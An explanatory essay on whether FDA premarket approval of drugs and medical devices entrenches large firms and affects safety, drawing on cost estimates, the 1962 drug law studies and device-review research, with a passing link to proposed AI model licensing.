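# Premarket Approval, Market Concentration and Safety: Evidence from Drugs and Medical Devices, and the Case of AI Licensing

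## What is premarket approval, and what would entrenchment look like?

Premarket approval bars a firm from selling a product until a regulator has reviewed evidence about it and agreed to the sale. Governments around the world apply it to medicines, and many apply some form of it to the riskier medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates both. Much of what economists know about the effects of approval comes from drugs and devices the FDA has reviewed. Their findings now interest a wider public because lawmakers, researchers and at least one large technology company have proposed licences for the most capable AI models.

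Critics of premarket approval argue that its cost keeps small firms out of a market and so protects incumbents, the firms already established there. Some defenders answer that a few well-supervised firms are safer than many. This debate mixes three questions: whether approval concentrates a market, whether concentration makes products safer or more dangerous, and whether approval itself makes products safer through its tests and refusals, whatever happens to the number of firms. Answering one does not settle the others. For example, a rule could drive half the firms out of a market and still save lives because its tests catch poisonous products, or it could leave the number of firms unchanged without improving safety.

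### Four tools for a dangerous product

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define approval regulation as a combination of two features. The regulator makes the firm test the product, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. A rule that makes firms test and publish but lets them sell regardless of the results doesn't meet this definition, and neither does an entry permit that requires no tests. The two features strengthen each other, because firms run the tests the way the regulator wants when approval depends on the results. Most of the cost of approval comes from the tests rather than the final decision.

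Licensing, in the ordinary sense, attaches to a firm: the government permits it to carry on an activity. American mammography clinics are an example. Under a 1992 law listed in the FDA's *A History of Medical Device Regulation & Oversight in the United States*, they need accreditation and a federal certificate, and they must pass an inspection every year. Registration is much weaker. A device maker that registers has told the regulator where it operates and what it makes, and the FDA warns buyers that an entry in its registration database does not mean that anyone has approved the product. (Some sellers display official-looking "registration certificates" all the same. The agency issues none.)

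Under liability, a firm can sell without permission, but injured customers can sue it afterward, and the prospect of paying damages gives it a reason to be careful. That incentive is weaker when the firm has too few assets to cover the harm it might cause. If a company with $5 million in assets causes $50 million of harm, it pays $5 million and closes, so the threat of damages gives it no reason to consider the other $45 million. Economists call such a firm judgment-proof.

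In practice the tools overlap. The FDA evaluates a product, but the permission to sell it belongs to the applicant. The FDA's *PMA Approvals* page describes the approval of a high-risk device as "in effect, a private license", and the U.S. Supreme Court observed in a 1973 case about pills made from citrus-peel extract that a new drug application is personal to the manufacturer that files it. A rival with an identical product therefore cannot simply rely on someone else's approval to start selling. Approval can also protect a firm from liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that approval of a high-risk device blocks many lawsuits under state law, and Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, notes that many moderate-risk devices also had substantial protection in the 1990s. Lifting a premarket rule can therefore both end the review and expose the firm to lawsuits.

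### How the FDA reviews drugs and devices

Congress built the American system in three steps. In 1938, after a legally marketed elixir had killed 107 people, many of them children, it made manufacturers submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the tranquilizer thalidomide had caused deaths and birth defects in Europe, it made them also prove that the drug works. In 1976, after a Senate inquiry had found 10,000 injuries from faulty devices, 731 of them fatal, it extended premarket review to medical devices. (These figures come from the FDA.) Drug approval in the full sense dates from the 1962 law, which required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold. Until then, an application had taken effect automatically unless the FDA objected.

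Before testing a drug on people, a company tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then files an investigational new drug application and may begin human trials unless the FDA objects within 30 days. Phase I trials use a small number of volunteers to find a dose and look for acute side effects. Phase II and Phase III trials give the drug to larger groups of people who have the disease, to see whether it works and to keep checking for harm. The company then sends everything to the FDA in a new drug application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, reviewers ask whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is right, and whether the manufacturing methods will keep the drug pure and at the proper strength. Because all drugs have adverse effects, "safe" means that the benefits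 outweigh the risks. A standard review takes about ten months, and the FDA aims for six for drugs with priority status.

The amount of evidence the FDA expects has changed over time. The statute requires "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, which the agency long interpreted as two convincing trials. In February 2026, Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, announced on the agency's behalf that one sound trial plus confirmatory evidence would become the default. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance issued in June, explains how a company can meet the standard that way. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that the most common number of studies behind a newly approved drug had already been one since 2017.

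A generic drug, which is chemically and therapeutically identical to one already on the market, has a much shorter route to approval. Its maker must show that the copy delivers the same active ingredient to the body at the same rate, but does not have to repeat the trials that established the original's safety and effectiveness. The company that first brings a drug to market therefore bears the heavy cost of approval.

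The FDA sorts devices by risk. Class I covers simple devices such as elastic bandages. It makes up 47% of devices by the FDA's count, and most of them need no premarket review. Class II, another 43%, includes powered wheelchairs and some pregnancy tests. The maker of a Class II device usually files a 510(k), which compares the new device with a "predicate", a similar device already legally on sale. The FDA clears the new device if it finds the two substantially equivalent. They must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the difference must raise no new kind of safety question, and data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The FDA usually decides within 90 days.

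The remaining 10%, including pacemakers and breast implants, are in Class III. These devices need Premarket Approval (PMA) in the FDA's narrower sense of the term, which requires the firm to supply scientific evidence that the particular device is safe and effective, usually including clinical studies. If the FDA finds that a new device has no equivalent in the lower classes, the device automatically goes into Class III, even if it is not especially dangerous, unless its maker persuades the agency to place it lower. The FDA can also move a whole type of device to a lower class once experience has clarified the risks, which is called down-classification.

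### Concentration is not entrenchment

Entrenchment is a lasting advantage that a rule gives incumbents over firms that would otherwise enter or grow. The 1976 device law contains a small, clear example. A device that a firm was selling before 28 May 1976, and has not significantly changed since, needs no 510(k). According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* page, this exemption belongs to the firm that owned the device at the time, so a competitor that brings out a similar one later must file a 510(k).

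The value of such an advantage depends on the size of the hurdle the incumbent avoids. For a near copy the hurdle is a 510(k), which is modest. For Class III devices it could be a PMA, but makers of the old devices did not have to submit one until the FDA issued a regulation requiring it. The FDA also let later devices wait if they were equivalent to the old ones, while Class III devices with no such equivalent needed a PMA from the start. This is also a kind of protection, though it protects old designs more than old companies.

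Concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a market's sales, is easier to measure. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share of sales. Ten equal firms have 10% each, which gives 10 × 10² = 1,000. Five equal firms have 20% each, which gives 5 × 20² = 2,000. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of countless tiny sellers scores close to 0. Squaring gives big firms more weight than their share of sales alone would. If one firm has 40% of a market and six others have 10% each, the HHI is 1,600 + 600 = 2,200, which is higher than for the five equal firms even though this market has two more firms.

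A high HHI does not show that a regulator caused the concentration. Patents give a drug's inventor a temporary monopoly with or without an FDA. Some products cost so much to develop that only a few firms would attempt them under any rules, and sometimes one firm has most of the sales because its product is better. Carpenter and Ezell suspect, though they grant that nobody has proved it, that approval is only feasible in industries that already resemble an oligopoly, a market of few large firms. If they are right, we would expect to find approval in concentrated industries even if it had concentrated none of them. The HHI also depends on how the market is defined. Many firms make medicines, but far fewer compete to treat any one disease.

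A market can also be entrenched without being highly concentrated. If the same ten firms hold equal shares for thirty years because no other firm can afford the trials, the HHI stays at 1,000 throughout.

Changes in entry are better evidence. If a rule entrenches incumbents, the number of first-time applicants should fall after it takes effect, relative to similar products it does not cover, and recover when the regulator relaxes it. Economists call this comparison difference-in-differences, and it is useful here because entry rises and falls for many reasons. The type of entrant also matters. Rogers counts firms that have never submitted a device to the FDA separately from established firms that expand into a new type of device. Both add a competitor, but only a rise in the first group suggests that outsiders are getting in.

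### How approval can change safety

Premarket approval can make products safer, most obviously through screening. The regulator refuses bad products, and firms drop others because they expect a refusal. Firms also test more, because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than they would set for themselves, and some of the extra tests reveal dangers they did not know about.

Approval also changes how many firms make a product, and which ones. The effect on safety is hard to predict. A firm that never enters might have been careless, or it might have had a better design that would have forced its competitors to improve. The firms that remain are likely to be larger, with more to lose in court and so more reason to be careful. But when one company supplies half the market, a single defect can reach half the patients.

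Premarket approval also keeps old products in use longer. While a new hip implant is in testing and review, surgeons fit the older one. The delay causes injuries if the new implant is safer and prevents them if it is more dangerous. A count of injuries before and after a rule change combines all of these effects, so a fall in injuries does not by itself show that the screening worked.

A regulator can make two kinds of error: a false approval, which lets a bad product through, and a false rejection, which keeps a good one out. A long delay has the same effect as a false rejection while it lasts. The debate over whether to require one successful trial or two shows how reducing one error can increase the other. By convention, a trial succeeds if chance alone would produce a result that favourable no more than 2.5% of the time, so 250 of 10,000 inert drugs would pass a single trial. If the regulator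 requires two independent successes, about 6 would pass (0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625). Prasad and Makary give these figures.

If the drug works and each trial is large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting the effect, a common target, a regulator that requires one successful trial wrongly rejects 10% of good drugs. A regulator that requires two rejects 19%, because both trials succeed only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. The stricter rule cuts false approvals of useless drugs fortyfold but nearly doubles false rejections of good ones, and the firm must also pay for a second trial. Prasad and Makary reply to the worry about false approvals that developers today seldom test inert substances, and that knowledge of how a drug acts in the body can provide much of the evidence a second trial would.

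### The rival claims

Rogers traces the critics' case to the economist Sam Peltzman, writing in 1973. The strongest version doesn't assume that officials are corrupt or incompetent. A trial costs a large firm and a start-up roughly the same, so it takes up a far larger share of the start-up's budget. A company that has taken ten products through review also knows what the reviewers want, while a newcomer has to pay to find out. The FDA (2026) acknowledges that the requirements for early human trials can be particularly hard on smaller companies without large regulatory teams. As a result, some potential competitors never enter the market, and the incumbents can charge more and have less reason to replace ageing products. On this view, approval can leave patients less safe even if the regulator never lets a bad product through, because safer replacements arrive late or not at all.

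Defenders of premarket approval make two arguments, which are in tension. The first, which Rogers attributes to the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, is that approval encourages entry by building demand. Patients and doctors cannot judge a new medicine by looking at it, so without a check they trust, they would stay with the names they know. Approval gives an unknown firm credibility it could not have earned alone.

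The other argument is that approval does leave fewer firms, and that this is a good thing. A regulator can get to know a few dozen companies and follow their tests, but not thousands. Large companies also have assets that a court can seize and future earnings to protect. Carpenter and Ezell point out that in medicine the newest products earn the most, so even a profitable company depends on future approvals, and good standing with the regulator can make those approvals likelier and faster. By the same reasoning, a start-up with a single product has much less to lose by cutting corners. But if approval draws newcomers in, as Carpenter and colleagues argue, it will not produce the small, closely watched group of firms that this argument depends on.

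## Why does approval cost small firms more?

A clinical trial is a fixed cost, meaning that it does not grow with output. A firm recovers this cost by raising the price of each unit, and the more units it sells, the less it has to raise the price.

*FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation* (Makower, Meer and Denend, 2010) reports that getting a high-risk device through approval costs an average of $75 million, based on a survey of device makers. At that cost, approval adds $250 per unit for a firm that expects to sell 300,000 heart devices, and $2,500 per unit for a smaller rival that expects to sell 30,000. If the market price leaves $2,000 per device after manufacturing, the larger firm keeps $1,750, while the smaller one would lose $500 on every sale. The smaller firm therefore never applies, and the regulator has no refusal to record.

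Delay widens the gap. Investors who have put $75 million into a device could have earned a return elsewhere, and every year of waiting costs them that return, which economists call the cost of capital. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, give a range of 8.1% to 14.5% a year after inflation for drug companies, and note that the rate depends partly on a company's size and its range of products. Suppose the larger firm pays the lowest rate and the smaller one the highest, and both wait an extra year after spending the money:

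| | Larger firm | Smaller firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sales | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| Approval cost per unit | $250 | $2,500 |
| Cost of capital | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| Cost of a year's delay | $6.1 million | $10.9 million |
| Delay cost per unit | $20 | $363 |

The delay costs the smaller firm about 18 times as much per unit. Its lower sales account for a factor of 10, and its higher cost of capital accounts for a further factor of 1.8.

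A company with other products on sale can also pay its staff from revenue while it waits for approval. A start-up has to go back to its investors, and if they decline, it has to abandon the device, however good it is. Makower and colleagues estimated that each extra month in the approval process for a high-risk device cost a firm more than $740,000. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* (2026) points out that a patent's term starts when the inventor files for it, so a longer assessment leaves fewer years of protected sales.

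This arithmetic depends on how much a product will sell, not on how big its maker is. A start-up could sell 300,000 units of a popular device, while a large company might sell 3,000 units of a treatment for a rare disease. But larger firms usually sell more of each product. DiMasi, Grabowski and Vernon (1995) found in *R&D Costs, Innovative Output and Firm Size in the Pharmaceutical Industry* that sales per new drug rise markedly with firm size. A start-up can get around the problem by selling itself to a company with a large sales force, as many device start-ups do. Patients still get the device, but the market has one fewer independent competitor.

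### What it costs to develop a drug

Published estimates of the cost of developing a new drug differ by a factor of about three. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) gives the highest, $2.56 billion per approved drug in 2013 dollars, or $2.87 billion including research after approval. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated $879 million in 2018 dollars, also including research after approval. Olivier Wouters and two co-authors published an estimate in 2020 that falls in between, with a mean of $1.34 billion and a median of $985 million, according to *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)*.

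Estimates of what it costs to develop a drug differ largely because they count different things. Sertkaya and colleagues estimate that the cash spent on a single drug that succeeds averages $173 million. But only about 8.5% of drugs that enter laboratory and animal testing reach the market, and the successes have to pay for the rest. Dividing the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug at that stage will be approved raises the figure to $516 million. Adding an 11% annual return on the money that the company ties up for years brings it to $879 million, about five times the cash cost.

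The rate of return accounts for much of each estimate. In DiMasi's study, it raises the figure from $1.4 billion of actual spending, including failures, to $2.56 billion. But it does not explain why the three studies' estimates differ, since all three use nearly the same rate (10.5% in the two earlier studies).

The samples differ much more. DiMasi and his co-authors surveyed ten companies about 106 drugs, and outsiders cannot check the answers because the companies' data are confidential. Wouters used figures that companies had published for investors. Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues (2022) explain in *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs* that such figures existed for only 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018, and that most of the companies behind those 63 were small or mid-sized. Sertkaya's team built its estimate from the price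 per patient in thousands of negotiated trial contracts. Their cash cost for human trials, $117 million per drug candidate, is about a third of DiMasi's $339 million. They concede that their estimate may be too low because trial databases lag and miss some early and foreign trials.

Firm size probably matters most when drugs fail. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (2025) estimates a median direct cost of $150 million for 38 drugs approved in 2019. Adding the cost of capital raised the median to $193 million, and adding the cost of abandoned drugs raised it to $708 million. At Sertkaya's 8.5% success rate, a company with 20 independent candidates has an 83% chance of at least one approval, compared with 8.5% for a company with a single candidate. Large firms can treat failure as a running expense, but it often puts a small firm out of business.

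Part of the small firm's disadvantage would exist without the FDA. Some drugs fail because they do not work, and a careful company would want to know that under any rules. The 1995 study also found that research cost per approved drug falls with firm size, and that the economies of scale were greatest in discovery and preclinical work, before the expensive human trials that approval requires. The later estimates do not show that small firms spend more per drug. Wouters's mostly smaller companies reported lower costs than DiMasi's larger ones, though the methods differ too much for a clean comparison. The mechanism requires only that a similar cost weigh more heavily on a firm with less to sell.

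According to Sertkaya and colleagues, human trials account for 68% of the cash cost of a successful drug, and the FDA application and review for only 1.5%. An average Phase III trial enrols about 630 patients at about $53,000 each, or roughly $33 million in total. A company that needs one such trial instead of two, under the FDA's new default, saves about that much. The saving matters most to firms with the fewest sales over which to spread the cost of trials.

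### Devices, and a survey to handle with care

The most quoted figures for devices come from a survey by Makower and colleagues. Respondents spent an average of $31 million to take a moderate-risk device from concept to 510(k) clearance, including $24 million on stages that depended on or related to the FDA. For a high-risk device on the PMA route, they spent an average of $94 million, including the $75 million on FDA-linked stages used in the example above.

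These averages come from an unusual group of firms. The median respondent had 33 employees, and most were venture-backed companies with a single product family. They volunteered after being invited by trade associations for device makers and venture capital. Some of the researchers had industry ties, including Makower, who ran a device company and was a partner in a venture fund. PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the method. About a third of the respondents had gone through the PMA route, although in 2009 the FDA approved only 15 original PMAs and cleared about 3,000 devices under 510(k). Makower and his coauthors acknowledge that their respondents were probably working on novel devices that needed clinical data, not simple extensions of existing ones.

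A typical 510(k) must cost far less than $24 million. If all 3,000 clearances in 2009 had cost that much, the industry would have spent $72 billion on them in one year, well over half of the $123 billion of products it shipped in 2006. The figure better describes what a start-up with a new idea spends when the FDA asks it for clinical evidence. Even then, "FDA-related" spending includes trials that some firms would have run anyway to persuade surgeons. The survey shows what small firms pay, but it includes too few large companies to show whether they pay less.

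The fees that the FDA charges are a much smaller matter. The FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* page lists these for the year that began on 1 October 2026:

| Application | Standard fee | Small-business fee |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 |
| De Novo (a request to put a novel device in a lower class) | $191,020 | $47,755 |
| PMA | $636,732 | $159,183 |

Firms with gross receipts or sales of $100 million or less qualify for the reduced rates. Many firms do, as the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments FY2028-2032 (MDUFA VI)* counts 51% of 510(k) submitters and 81% of De Novo submitters as small businesses. Each device establishment also pays $13,785 a year to register, though the FDA may waive this fee after the first year for a small business in financial hardship.

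The 75% discount on the PMA fee does little for small firms, because even the full fee is less than 1% of the $75 million cost of approval. The discount saves the smaller firm in the example about $16 a unit, against an approval cost of $2,500 a unit. A regulator that wanted to offset the fixed cost would have to address the cost of the trials rather than the fee.

### The price of going first

Experience with the reviewers also favours established firms. Regulators and firms interviewed for *Navigating Medical Device Certification*, a study of the European rules, described small companies with no such expertise in house and larger ones with whole departments for it. Rogers likewise found that inexperienced firms gained most when the FDA relaxed its rules for some devices. (Large firms may also get quicker reviews, which is a separate advantage.)

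Sometimes the regulator hasn't yet worked out what to require. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) studied high-risk devices that went through the PMA route between 1977 and 2007 (847 approvals in an earlier version of the paper). The first device of its kind spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in the approval process than later ones. By Stern's rough calculation, a delay of that length costs at least 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market, which would be about $6.6 million on the survey's figure of $94 million.

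Stern found that unfamiliar technology explained little of the delay in approval. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives her example of the implantable defibrillator. The FDA approved the first one in 1983, yet some modified models that received a new product code from 1998 on still took longer, despite the agency's years of experience with such devices. Written guidance on what to submit and how the agency would judge it did shorten approval. After the FDA published guidance for nine types of device, later entrants were approved about 40% faster, a saving of 6.1 months according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*. The saving ranged from 2.8 months for heart valves to 6.6 for drug-eluting stents.

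The pioneer pays to work out what the test should be, and its competitors get the answer free. This penalizes firms for being early rather than small, and a small firm could even profit by coming second. But small firms do seem to avoid going first. In a 2014 version of the study, Stern reported that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. She takes this as consistent with higher costs for firms short of money, and the evidence supports no stronger conclusion. The comparison is fair in that both groups build the same type of device, but followers build it after another firm has shown that it works and that hospitals will buy it. A small firm might prefer to wait for that news even if FDA approval took no time.

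Fixed costs alone do not easily explain the difference between devices and drugs. FDAnews reports that small companies made up between 7% and 17% of pioneers in devices and between 36% and 55% in drugs. Yet a drug costs many times more to develop, so if cost decided who went first, the share of small companies should be lower in drugs. Stern's explanation is that drugs are fairly alike and the FDA has regulated them for decades, so applicants know what the agency will ask for. A small firm may find it easier to raise a large sum for a predictable test than a smaller sum for a test that nobody has yet defined.

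### Can approval help an unknown firm?

*Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2010) models how approval builds demand. In the model, a firm experiments on a product of uncertain quality, then submits it to the regulator or withdraws it. Buyers who see the product on sale can infer that somebody has tested it and that many of the worst products dropped out before reaching the market.

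Suppose that half of all new devices from unknown firms are worth +100 to a patient and the other half are worth −100. Their average value is zero, so a doctor with a familiar device worth 20 will never try one. Now suppose a regulator requires a trial that passes every good device and stops nine in ten of the bad ones. Of 100 devices, 50 good and 5 bad ones reach the market, and their average value is about 82, so the doctor has a reason to switch. She considers only the average, which makes her indifferent to risk, and Carpenter and colleagues find that approval can increase use even among such buyers. A famous manufacturer gains less from approval because people already trust its name.

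If this effect usually outweighed the cost, unknown firms should do worse when a regulator relaxes its rules. Rogers's result for inexperienced firms suggests the opposite. But it comes from types of device that doctors already knew well, and those that moved from Class III to Class II still faced some FDA review. Confidence should matter most for a new kind of product from a new company, which Rogers's data do not cover.

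Small and medium-sized companies accounted for 64% of the new drugs (strictly, new molecular entities) approved in 2018, according to a Congressional Budget Office count cited by Sertkaya and colleagues. This rules out the crudest version of the critics' claim, that approval shuts small firms out altogether. It doesn't show whether approval helped them, because we don't know how many would have been selling drugs without it.

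As I read the model, the confidence that approval creates can help a start-up only so much, because it comes after the firm has paid to get approved. Until then, the firm has to persuade investors, who worry about whether the product will be approved at all. The people Makower and colleagues interviewed said that the rising cost of approval was pushing money out of devices and into other industries. Annual venture investment in devices had fallen by $1 billion since 2008, but the financial crisis struck that year and would have reduced it anyway.

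## Did drug approval rules concentrate the drug industry?

The classic test is the 1962 law that made American companies prove their drugs work and submit their plans for human trials to the FDA. It raised the cost of introducing a drug sharply and at a known date. In the five years before the law, companies introduced 233 new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active compound that nobody had sold before. They introduced 93 in the next five years and 76 in the five after that. Economists have argued ever since about how much of this fall the law caused and which companies bore it.

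### Peltzman's estimate and its critics

The best-known estimate of how the 1962 law affected the number of new drugs comes from a 1973 study by the economist Sam Peltzman, who began the critics' case. He assumed that companies bring out more new drugs when demand for medicine grows. He fitted a model to data from 1948 to 1962, using measures such as the number of prescriptions, then projected how many drugs would have appeared afterwards under the old rules. He attributed the whole gap between the projected and actual numbers to the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives the result as a fall from 41 new drugs a year to 16, or about 60%.

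Peltzman then asked what patients had gained in return. If companies had been fooling doctors into prescribing useless drugs, demand for a new drug should have dropped once doctors had experience with it. He compared demand shortly after launch with demand four years later and found little difference even before 1962, so he concluded that the law had little waste to prevent. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* summarizes Peltzman's annual estimates. Consumers saved about $100 million on ineffective drugs, lost $300–400 million because fewer drugs and less information reached them, and lost another $50 million because existing drugs faced less competition and cost more. Peltzman compared the net loss to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. Most of the gross cost came from drugs that never appeared, and only about an eighth came from weaker competition among drugs already on sale.

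Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas pointed out in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978) that this method attributes the effects of everything that changed after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide had made doctors warier of new drugs and companies more afraid for their reputations. Toxicology had improved, so a careful company might have run more tests anyway. Chemists might also have used up the easier discoveries during the 1950s. The FDA favoured this last explanation, and its commissioner noted that drug introductions had also fallen in England, France and Germany.

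Grabowski and his co-authors compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of American law from other causes of the decline in new drugs. Britain had the same science and had suffered from thalidomide directly, but it did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. They counted the drugs that each country's industry discovered and introduced per dollar of research. They did not use total introductions because many drugs sold in Britain were American, and a stricter FDA would have reduced those too. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, their measure fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. So something other than American law was making drugs harder to find, but the United States had a further decline that Britain did not. They estimated that regulation multiplied the cost of a new drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, which was more than a third of the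 total increase over the decade.

Britain later provided a second, rougher test. Its own efficacy rule took effect in 1971, and its research output per dollar fell by 58% between the late 1960s and the early 1970s, compared with 26% in the United States. The British data include only two years before 1962, and Britain had begun reviewing drugs for safety in 1963, which would make the American effect look smaller than it was. Still, the comparison supports a more modest version of Peltzman's claim, that the American law caused a large part of the decline but not all of it.

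Later work on review times is consistent with this. In *Regulatory Review Time and Pharmaceutical R&D*, Chorniy, Bailey and colleagues (2019) found one fewer drug in development, on average, in disease categories where the FDA had taken three months longer to approve earlier drugs. They controlled for the length of each application's paperwork, but a difficult disease could still slow reviewers and also discourage companies from developing drugs for it.

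The other main objection is that the missing drugs were no loss. At Senate hearings in 1973, the FDA argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman replied that the FDA's ratings were subjective and that an unpublished version of the same list showed a decline. Sales provide a check that does not depend on ratings. Between 1957–61 and 1967–71, the number of new drugs fell by 67%, while their combined sales in their first three years fell by 40%. The missing drugs were therefore smaller sellers than average, which fits the FDA's argument. But the loss of useless products alone cannot explain a 40% fall in sales, unless doctors had been buying them on a large scale. According to Mulligan, drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it.

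Sales are an imperfect guide to medical value, though, and so is economists' judgment. Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman at the hearings to name one valuable drug that British patients had and Americans lacked. Peltzman said he was no pharmacologist but mentioned two heart drugs, including practolol. Practolol turned out to damage the eyes and other organs, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

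### Which companies stopped introducing drugs

A fall in the number of new drugs does not by itself favour large companies. For that, the burden has to fall unevenly. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, published the figures in 1977 ("ethical" drugs are prescription drugs):

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
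| Firms introducing at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest firms' share of new-drug sales | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
| Four largest firms' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Some of the drop from 51 firms to 23 is to be expected. When companies introduce a third as many drugs, fewer companies will introduce any, even if chance alone decides which. The number of firms fell proportionally less than the number of drugs. The four largest firms' share of new-drug sales is better evidence, because it nearly doubled while their share of the whole market stayed flat. It rose only in the second period, perhaps because drugs already in development in 1962 took some years to reach the market. With only 76 new drugs, the rise could also reflect a few best-sellers.

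In Britain, by comparison, the number of firms introducing a new drug fell only from 48 to 44 between 1962–66 and 1967–71, and the four largest firms' share of new-drug sales fell from 39.9% to 14.5%. Part of the drop in their share came from American companies bringing fewer new drugs to Britain. Still, the British figures are no evidence that large companies everywhere were gaining an advantage for scientific reasons.

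Grabowski and Vernon explain the American pattern partly by geography. A multinational company could launch a drug abroad, where the rules were lighter, then earn money and learn from patients' experience while the FDA reviewed it. Two-thirds of the American discoveries that reached Britain in 1960–62 had already gone on sale in the United States, compared with 29% in 1972–74. American law banned the export of unapproved drugs, so a company needed a foreign factory to launch abroad first. A small company could instead license its drug to a foreign firm, but it had to find one and convince it that the drug was worth having.

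Thomas (1990) studied this question most directly in *Regulation and Firm Size*. He measured size by research spending and used British productivity trends to control for changes unrelated to the FDA. He found "devastating" reductions in research productivity at smaller American companies and moderate ones at the largest. The largest companies apparently benefited overall, because the sales they gained from reduced competition more than made up for their lower research productivity.

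An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a large company sells $1 billion of existing drugs a year and expects another $200 million from new ones, while a small company sells $20 million of existing drugs and expects $20 million from new ones. A new rule cuts the large company's new-drug revenue by 20% and the small company's by 75%. Because fewer new products now compete with the old ones, both companies sell 5% more of their existing drugs. The large company loses $40 million on new drugs and gains $50 million on existing ones. The small company loses $15 million and gains $1 million. The large company comes out ahead, even though the rule makes its own research less productive, because its existing sales are so much larger.

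Thomas's result meets the definition of entrenchment, but the industry as a whole did not become concentrated in the ordinary sense. If the four largest firms together hold 26.1% of sales, the HHI cannot exceed about 700, however they divide that share. A handful of companies therefore did not take over the American drug market in the decade after 1962, although a national total can hide a near-monopoly in drugs for one disease.

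### Small inventors and large sellers

The 1962 rules did not shut small companies out for good, since a great many of them invent drugs today. In a survey with data through 2011, the economists Danzon and Keuffel describe thousands of small firms entering the industry over about two decades. In 2021, the Congressional Budget Office reported that companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue had more than 70% of the nearly 3,000 drugs then in Phase III trials and had developed about a third of the new drugs approved since 2009. The share of approvals is higher when medium-sized companies are included, at 64% in 2018.

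Several factors could explain why small companies had 70% of late-stage candidates but only a third of approvals. Their share was growing, and approvals reflect research that began years earlier. Their candidates may also fail more often. And large companies buy many promising drugs before they reach the FDA.

Synthetic human insulin is an early example of this division of labour. Genentech, a start-up founded in 1976, worked out how to make the hormone in bacteria, which didn't require a sales force or a regulatory department. It licensed the product to Eli Lilly, which had sold insulin for decades. Lilly took it through trials to FDA approval in 1982.

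Since then, contract research organizations have also made it easier for a small company to go further on its own. They run trials for a fee, hiring the doctors, recruiting the patients, monitoring the data and often preparing the application. A company with one drug can therefore use staff who have dealt with the FDA many times instead of building up that experience itself, though the trial still costs as much.

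Venture capital helps with the cost of the trials, because investors can pay one stage at a time. Suppose the three phases of human testing cost $5 million, $20 million and $60 million, that half of drugs pass Phase I, and that 30% of those pass Phase II. An investor who had to commit everything at the start would need $85 million. An investor who can stop after a failure spends $5 million for certain, $20 million half of the time, and $60 million 15% of the time, which averages $24 million. The most expensive trial comes last, when investors have the most evidence about the drug. If a large company buys the drug before Phase III, the start-up's investors don't pay for that trial.

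This arrangement moves the fixed cost of approval to a larger company but doesn't remove it. So approval probably now has less influence on who starts developing a drug than on who finishes. It is hard to say how much less, because a start-up would often sell to a large company even without an FDA. Persuading doctors across a country to prescribe a drug takes a large sales force, and a company with many products can negotiate more easily with insurers.

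One FDA programme suggests that dealing with the regulator is still a real part of the burden. Since 2012, the agency has granted some promising drugs for serious conditions a "breakthrough therapy" designation, under which senior officials advise the company closely on trial design. The standard for approval stays the same. *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (Chandra, Kao and colleagues, 2022) matched these drugs with similar ones from before the programme and found that the designation cut clinical development time by 23%, with no increase in reported harms per patient. The designation goes to drugs with unusually strong early results, so ordinary drugs might gain less. But the effect was greatest for less experienced firms, which suggests that they hadn't already known what the FDA wanted.

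A large company that buys a drug project may also end it. *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), by Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma, found that acquired projects were less likely to continue if the new owner already sold a competing product. The effect was strongest when the buyer faced few competitors or its own patent had years left to run, which is when a new rival would have cost it most. This suggests that buyers were not just quicker to spot bad drugs because they knew the disease well. Acquisitions of competing projects also clustered just below the size at which companies had to notify the antitrust authorities. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions in their sample were made to stop a future competitor.

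Approval rules make these deals more effective, though they did not create the motive for them. If anyone could launch a similar drug within months, buying one rival would achieve little. When a replacement needs years of trials, the owner of the established drug may have only one or two competing projects to worry about. However, most acquisitions are not of this kind, and the hope of a sale is a large part of why investors fund small companies.

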